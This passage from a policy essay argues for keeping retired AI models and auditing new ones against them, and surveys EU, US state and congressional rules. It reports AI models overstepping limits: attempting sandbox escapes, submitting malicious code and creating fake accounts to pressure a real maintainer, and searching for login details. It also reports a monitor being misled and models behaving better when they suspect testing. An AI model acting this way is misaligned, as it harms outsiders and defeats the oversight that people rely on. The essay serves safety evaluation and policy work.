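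The older model may also have worse faults. Besides the impossible security exercise, Anthropic tested whether models would try to break out of a sandbox (a restricted computing environment) to finish ordinary programming work. This table shows the share of runs in which each model misbehaved.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
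| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A customer who went back from Mythos 5 to Opus 4.8 would have had a model that behaved better on both tests. Going back to Sonnet 4.6 would have reduced the harmful actions but increased the attempts to leave the sandbox. Waiting for Mythos 5.1 would have brought a large improvement on both, although Opus 4.6 and 4.7 still did better in the security exercise. Anthropic cautions that its automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour and that the exact ranking of the models depends on how the tester works. But a developer would still have to test an older model before going back to it, and for more than the fault that prompted the return.

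An earlier checkpoint of the same model doesn't necessarily have fewer faults either. Opus 5's average score for biased reasoning was about 4.4 early in its reinforcement learning and 1.7 near the end. Restoring the early checkpoint would have brought back a fault that later training had largely removed.

Returning to an older model also leaves the training data unchanged. Replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 would have given users a model that mentioned goblins somewhat less, but the next model trained on GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples could have learned the habit again. To avoid the habit completely, OpenAI would have had to return to a model from before GPT-5.1, and perhaps to an even older one, since OpenAI thinks the habit may have started earlier. Any other companies that had trained on the affected models' answers would have had to clean their own data, as OpenAI did.

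### Comparisons that companies already make

Developers and government testers often compare new models with older ones, although no preservation pledge requires it. Anthropic reports the results of its standard alignment audit in every system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company says that Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 still sometimes reason in a biased way, but much less often than older models. Earlier cards described related behaviour. Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a business test after calling the practice unethical, and Mythos Preview searched a computer for users' login details.

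A comparison can show what two models share, if the testers measure each one and report both results. In the April risk report, Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but adds that, like Opus 4.6, it sometimes takes "concerning actions to work around obstacles". An audit that listed only the differences between the two models would have omitted this shared behavior.

UK AISI has compared Claude models before release at least twice. *Investigating models for misalignment* covers a pre-release copy of Opus 4.5 alongside Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Later, in a collaboration with Anthropic, AISI tested whether pre-release copies of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research, and ran the same tests on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

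In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. The tests covered hallucination, scheming and resistance to users' attempts to get around the rules. Such tests give each company a comparison from outside its own family of models, though these models were already on sale.

These comparisons mostly used models that were still in service. The table includes *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, an AISI study by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (October 2026).

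| Comparison | Newest Claude models tested | Older Claude models tested | Retired by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, first round | Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 | None |
| UK AISI, second round | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 (both pre-release) | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | None |
| Anthropic, incident replays | Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 | Seven, back to Opus 4.6 | None |
| Anthropic, biased-reasoning test | Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 | Nine, back to Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
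| Järviniemi and colleagues | Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 | None |

The one exception came after an incident, not before a release. Anthropic was investigating a known fault and already knew what to measure, so the case is a weaker example of an archive's use than it appears.

Independent researchers have fewer options. According to its deprecations page, Anthropic will retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, and most outsiders who want to compare it with a newer Claude will have to do so before then. They also have less control over test conditions than they used to, because Claude models from 4.7 onwards reject any change to the temperature or top-p settings, and the latest version of Anthropic's programming interface no longer includes either.

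### AISI's replay of the July incident

The study by Järviniemi and colleagues concerns a separate incident during AISI's own testing in July 2026. Mythos 5 had failed to solve a security exercise, so it turned to a real software project on GitHub. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

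In long AI tasks, when a model's record of its work grows too long, software replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from the summary. For the replay, the researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the computer's responses, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person.

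With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise, but it still attacked every time with all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Of the six other models in this part of the study, all but Opus 5.5 also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said it would hurt someone.

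The researchers then tested eight models in 100 new simulated exercises to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Among the later Claude models, the rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. It was also zero for GPT-5.5. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

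Järviniemi and colleagues don't conclude that the fall from 60% to almost nothing shows a successful repair. The newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that recognises the test may behave well because of it, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would remain in real use. They also lacked the information about training needed to find out why the rate fell.

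Opus 4.8's low rate is hard to interpret for a different reason. When it did not attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, rather than the harm. It also often ran out of room before finishing. A more capable model with the same attitude might have attacked more often, so the rise from 8% to 60% may partly reflect greater ability. Since Opus 4.8 was the oldest Claude in the study, the results can't show whether earlier models had the same attitude. Anthropic could investigate this with its archive, but it would have to choose tasks the older models could complete.

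### Whether voluntary comparison is enough

Developers have good commercial reasons to look for faults. A model that attacks strangers or inserts goblins into business reports will lose customers, and the developer knows the model better than any outside inspector. The biased-reasoning scores of Anthropic's models improved before the company began measuring the trait closely, apparently because of other changes to its training. After the incidents, Anthropic made the impossible security exercise and two related scenarios a standard part of its pre-release tests, and no preservation pledge required these tests or the training changes.

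Anthropic also published results that made its own product look bad and later corrected its account of them, which a company determined to hide its faults would not have done. In July it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, admitted that it had relied too much on the models' own statements, released the full Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR access to investigate.

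But developers have the strongest commercial incentive to look for faults that customers notice and dislike. An inherited preference that appears only under one system prompt may never cost the developer a sale, and people can even like sycophancy that harms them. An old reference model would be most useful for finding faults like these, which developers have the least commercial reason to look for.

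Developers also have little time. The earliest retirement dates that Anthropic publishes for its current models seem to fall exactly a year after each release. If so, it released 12 models on nine dates between 28 May and 9 November 2026, about one every three weeks. A comparison audit might take two days to compute, but understanding a strange result and retraining the model could take much longer than three weeks. A team under pressure to release might reasonably decide that a small, unexplained difference could wait for the next version.

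A developer can influence how a model looks by choosing which tests to report, even when every figure is accurate. Anthropic's data would let a developer report that Mythos 5 showed slightly less biased reasoning than Opus 4.8, or that it took severely harmful actions twice as often. In the incident replays, Opus 5 always declined to take the next step when it continued from the Mythos 5 transcript, and almost never declined when it continued from the internal research model's. Anthropic reported all of these results, but a less open company could have reported only the favorable ones, and readers would have had no way to know what was missing.

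Automated checks can add to the false confidence. Anthropic tried one of its monitoring systems, which uses Opus 4.8, on the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. AISI used Opus 5 to run its simulated exercises, including those that tested Opus 5. A Claude model may be good at examining other Claude models, but if it shares their blind spot, neither an old reference model nor a new one will help.

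Voluntary comparison has worked best after something had visibly gone wrong. A hidden defect may not lead a developer to compare a model with its older ones, and if the developer publishes no comparison, outsiders can't tell whether it checked and found nothing or never checked.

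## What laws and company rules require

Governments could remove this uncertainty by requiring developers to compare new models with old ones and publish the results. Most existing rules are about keeping records instead. A company can keep every document about a model but delete the model itself, or keep the model and never test it again.

| Duty | What it lets an investigator do | Example |
|---|---|---|
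| Keep documents | Read how the developer described and tested the model | EU AI Act, Article 18 |
| Keep logs | See what the system did in past cases | EU AI Act, Article 19 |
| Keep weights | Put new questions to the old model | Anthropic's voluntary pledge |
| Compare models | Find out how the new model differs from the old one | An optional shortcut in the EU's code of practice |

### European rules

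Articles 18 and 19 of the EU AI Act require providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to keep records, but not a working copy of the model. Article 18 requires the provider to keep certain documents for ten years after the system goes on the market. Ku and Siddiqui list these as the technical documentation, the records of the company's quality-management system, any documents from an outside body that assessed the system, and the declaration that it complies with EU law. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatic logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months.

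Ten years is about seven times the median lifespan in Siddiqui's census of retired models. Suppose a bank rejects a loan application on a model's recommendation, the developer retires the model a year later, and the applicant sues in the fifth year. The documents show how the provider tested the system, and the log, if it still exists, shows the decision. Neither shows whether the model would have recommended approving the same application from someone with a different name, which anyone looking for an inherited bias needs to know.

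The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI allows developers to compare a new model with one that has already been assessed. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 to help the developers of models such as GPT and Claude comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a developer may treat a model that has gone through the full risk assessment as a "safe reference model". If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk, the developer can skip some of the usual work, including independent external evaluation. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin, and the developer must know of no other difference likely to increase the risk.

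Reducing scrutiny through comparison is reasonable for dangerous abilities, because a model that is no better at designing a pathogen than one already judged acceptable probably adds little danger. This shortcut works badly for inherited defects. Suppose the reference model tends to ignore evidence that it is attacking real people, and its assessors missed this. A successor with the same tendency could qualify as similarly safe because the two models would have no known difference. The developer could probably also rely on benchmark scores it recorded years earlier, without running the old model again.

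### State laws and the White House Accord

American state AI laws mostly require transparency. According to the lawyer Tam, in *United States*, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers since January 2026 to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. The Institute for Law & AI also says the California and New York laws impose transparency and incident-reporting duties.

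An early version of the New York bill, posted on the State Senate's website, required a large developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol with the date of every revision. An investigator could learn from this record what precautions the company had planned, but would need the model to test whether they worked.

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is what the administration now calls AI. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

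The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it independently, and have a committee of the board oversee all of this. The first commitment, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), covers models "during training and deployment", and a retired model is in neither stage. None of the four quoted commitments mentions keeping old models or comparing them with new ones.

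CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Those standards could include comparison audits. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method, so one company's auditor might test old models while another's might only read reports.

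### Bills in Congress

Three bills in Congress would go further than the Accord, though none was law in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies would qualify. Each would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess its safety measures continuously. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that these verifiers could see the company's unredacted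 records at any time and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary. Each violation could cost up to $1 million per day.

The July text would require large developers to explain how they protect unpublished weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. It does not require them to keep a retired model's weights or compare versions in its definitions, verifier licensing rules or safety framework requirements. A company that deleted its own old model would not be making an unauthorised change.

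The regulator might still be able to require tests against older models under this text, even if Congress never mentions them. To get a licence, a verifier has to submit its proposed methods, and the regulator has to find every part of the plan adequate. The regulator also sets minimum requirements for assessments.

The same text could also make Anthropic's pledge enforceable. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. If Anthropic included its preservation pledge in its framework, the auditor would have to check the archive. Anthropic would have to present the pledge as a way of managing catastrophic risk, since that is the purpose of the frameworks.

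The bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A model that attacks outside systems might qualify, but one that passes on flattery or a slight bias in loan decisions almost certainly would not.

Under the bill, a model counts as a frontier model if its training used more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used to train any earlier model whose weights the developer modified. The definition doesn't explicitly include calculations used to train a model that only wrote training examples for the new one. A small model trained on a frontier model's answers could therefore inherit that model's faults without being covered by the bill.

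Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the July version would have replaced state frontier safety laws with federal rules, but the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in force. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would also rely on independent verifiers.

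The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would instead place government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. It would also let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. This power comes close to requiring companies to compare new models with older ones, because measuring growth takes such a comparison. But the comparison would cover abilities rather than faults, and a company could make it using old test scores. CAISI could also limit inputs, such as computing power, without comparing models at all.

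Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Anthropic's recently retired models were available for 12 to 14 months, so a model released on the day the bill passed might be retired before evaluators began their work.

A smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, could provide some of the information a comparison audit needs. It would direct CAISI to track how AI systems research and develop later ones, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. If CAISI collected the names of the models involved, it would have the start of an official record of model lineages.

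### Court orders

Courts can require a company to keep evidence it would otherwise delete. In the United States, companies generally have to preserve relevant material once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT's output logs, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its duty to keep new logs ended that September. The order concerned logs, but a retired model's weights would also be relevant in a lawsuit that depended on how the model behaved.

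Courts and regulators can also order a company to delete a model. In the same case, the newspaper asked the court to order the destruction of GPT models that incorporated its articles. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had developed using its customers' photos. European data-protection authorities concluded in December 2024 that they could order a developer to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed personal data.

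Deletion orders are harder to apply when one model has been trained on another's outputs. Suppose a court orders a company to delete model A because of its training data, but the company has already trained model B on A's answers. If the order covers everything derived from the data, the company may have to delete B too. If it covers only A, B keeps whatever it learned from A, and investigators lose the model they would most want to test. A court could reduce that loss by ordering tests of A before its deletion, or by having an outside custodian hold a sealed copy until all appeals are over.

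Legal risk can also discourage preservation. An old model that still runs could be used as evidence against its developer, so a cautious lawyer might recommend deleting it before anyone threatens to sue. A legal duty to keep weights would prohibit that deletion.

### Designing a comparison law

Most proposals for testing focus on the period before a model's public release. To avoid passing on defects, a developer should compare a model with older ones before it writes training data for its successor or grades the successor's answers. OpenAI found the cause of its models' goblin habit only after GPT-5.5 had started training. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use powerful new models to develop more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He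 proposed this to slow AI development, but it would also leave enough time to compare a new model with older ones and investigate any strange results.

Giving the auditor a deadline can undermine an audit requirement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release but not let it block the release. If CAISI doesn't finish in time, the developer may release the model anyway, so the rule's strength depends on CAISI's staffing. If five companies each released models as often as Anthropic did in the second half of 2026, CAISI would have to start a new evaluation about every four days. A safer rule would let the regulator extend the deadline if the developer had been slow to provide access.

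The law would also have to specify which models a new model must be compared with, so that the company would have to keep them. If it required comparison only with models the company still had, the company could avoid an awkward comparison by deleting the old model. A reasonable minimum would be the new model's immediate predecessor, an early ancestor, a model from an unrelated lineage, and the base model from before training on other models' outputs. The developer could propose the list, but the auditor should be able to add to it.

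Auditors need to be able to run all of these models. A right to see "records" may not include a right to ask a retired model questions, so a law should explicitly grant both. It should also give auditors access to the weights and to records of which models wrote, ranked or scored the training data. Amodei's outline would give embedded evaluators "employee-like access", which could cover all of this.

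Legislators should probably leave the choice of methods to the regulator, because methods change quickly. The Foundation for American Innovation makes this argument for the FRONTIER Act's system of licensed verifiers. But the law could still prevent some predictable abuses. If a model passed whenever the auditor found no statistically significant difference, companies would benefit from using very few prompts. For a fault that appears in about 20% of answers, 50 independent answers from each model would reliably reveal only gaps of about 22 percentage points or more, while 5,000 would reveal gaps as small as about 2 points. The regulator should therefore set the smallest difference an audit must be able to detect.

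It should also set absolute limits for the most serious faults, such as a 1% rate of severely harmful actions, because comparing two models will miss a fault they share. If a model does nothing severely harmful in 300 independent tests, its true rate of such actions in similar situations is probably below 1%.

The developer should publish each model's results separately, with the number of prompts and the names of the reference models, so that readers can see what the models have in common. Some details, such as prompts that make a model help with an attack, would have to go only to the regulator. The developer should also have to publish a report even when the audit finds nothing, so that outsiders know the audit took place.

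A law that automatically blocked release after any unexplained difference would punish harmless changes. The law could instead require the developer to explain each large difference and fix any harmful fault, even if an older model shares it. Until the developer has done this, the law might allow it to release the model with restrictions but not to train other models on the model's outputs. The heaviest penalties should be for skipping or hiding a test. If finding a fault brought the same penalty as concealing one, developers would have a reason not to look hard for faults.

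### Checking a model's declared ancestry

A developer could make a comparison audit less useful by leaving a model's true parent off the list. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that declaring a published model's ancestry is usually optional and relies on the developer's word. Researchers have developed tests that can check part of the declared ancestry.

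Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, use only the weights. Most language models consist of a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the numbers it receives. In the simplest case, two tables of weights produce the correction, and multiplying them gives a square table *M* with *d* rows. The researchers split it into two parts:

*M* = (*t* / *d*) *I* + *E*

Here *t* is the sum of the numbers on the table's diagonal, and *I* is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Independently trained models also have the first part, so it isn't evidence that two models are related. The remainder, *E*, is specific to one training history. The test measures how similar the two models' remainders are in each block and averages the results. Related models score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0.

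The researchers score the reference model against others known to be independent, and count the suspect model as related only if it scores higher than all of them. With 19 independent models, the chance of wrongly linking another independent model is at most 1 in 20, provided it is comparable to the 19.

In experiments with small models, the test ranked every related pair above every unrelated pair, even after the researchers had fine-tuned the related models, rounded their weights or removed some of them. It still worked when someone had rearranged the weights to disguise a copy without changing its behaviour. Among published models with the LLaMA-2 design, it correctly identified three as related to LLaMA-2 and seven as unrelated.

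This test doesn't show which of two related models came first, and it only works if both have the same number of layers and the same width. More importantly, it treats a student trained from fresh weights on a teacher's answers as unrelated to the teacher, so it would miss one way that models often inherit defects. The test is still useful because traits pass through unrelated data most easily between models that share a base. An auditor with both sets of weights could use it to find the pairs at greatest risk. It could also reveal that a supposedly independent reference model shares its starting weights with the model under test.

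Ogawa and colleagues can also work out which model came first without the weights, using the probabilities that models give to particular texts. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on legal questions to make model B, then fine-tunes B on medical questions to make model C. C gives higher probabilities than the base model to both the legal and the medical answers, but higher probabilities than B only to the medical ones, so B is the more likely parent. A program scores every possible parent-child pair this way and chooses the family tree with the highest total score.

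In tests on 25 family trees, the method identified the correct parent 74% of the time when the researchers used the actual training examples, compared with about 17% for random guessing in a tree of seven models. But the researchers knew every fine-tuning task and had every model in the tree. An outsider studying a commercial lineage would have neither that knowledge nor all the models, because companies don't release many of the models they use internally. The method also covers only fine-tuning, not training on another model's outputs.

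A similar approach might detect training on outputs, since a student model should assign unusually high probabilities to the teacher's answers it learned from. But those probabilities could also be high because both models learned the same phrases from the same web pages. Until someone develops a reliable test, auditors will need access to the developer's training records, and employees who report false records will need protection.

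### Costs and objections

Renting chips for these audits would not cost much. At the rental prices used earlier, testing four retired reference models with a trillion parameters each, for two days apiece, would cost about $29,000 to $43,000. A company releasing a model every three weeks would spend roughly $500,000 to $750,000 a year, and larger models would cost more. Auditors can reuse the old models' answers to standard questions, so they need to restart those models only for new questions. Salaries and delays would probably cost more than the chips. These costs could seriously burden a small company, which is a good reason to begin with the few largest developers.

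Trade secrets are a harder problem. In Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of the technology industry group NetChoice warned that the audits and data sharing in an earlier federal draft could put trade secrets at risk. A test that uses only prompts and answers reveals little that a customer couldn't have learned while the model was in service. Training records reveal much more, and might show that a company had trained on a competitor's outputs in violation of the competitor's terms of use. Such a company would have a strong motive to leave models off the list. A regulator could keep these records confidential, and the July FRONTIER Act provides for rules to protect trade secrets. Confidentiality would make honest disclosure easier, but a company that had broken a competitor's terms would still have a motive to hide it.

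A duty to keep weights raises more security concerns than a duty to compare them, because a law without exceptions could force a company to keep a model that is too dangerous to store. The regulator could allow deletion in such cases once the developer has tested the model and reported the results.

Companies might also pass the required tests without looking for anything new. They could train a model to do well on the published questions and hire the least demanding auditor. Some questions should therefore remain secret and change with every audit. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved proved unsafe and it had not warned about the problem. This would encourage verifiers to be careful, though perhaps only about faults large enough for someone to notice later. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and dozens of other groups urged the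 Senate in September to require independent audits, because companies can limit what voluntary ones cover. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, since there are only about five leading developers.

The best reason for caution is that the methods are immature. No existing method reliably finds faults that nobody has thought to look for, so a certificate based on these methods could give false reassurance. Regulators could test how well audits work by giving auditors a model with a deliberately planted fault and recording how often they find it. Simple comparisons of models' answers are ready for routine use, but comparisons of their internals should, for now, serve only as additional evidence and not decide whether a model passes.

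Weak testing methods are a poor reason to delay the duty to keep weights, base models and training records. A regulator can add a better test to an audit in 2030, but most of the models now in service will have been retired by then, and any that developers have deleted can't be tested.
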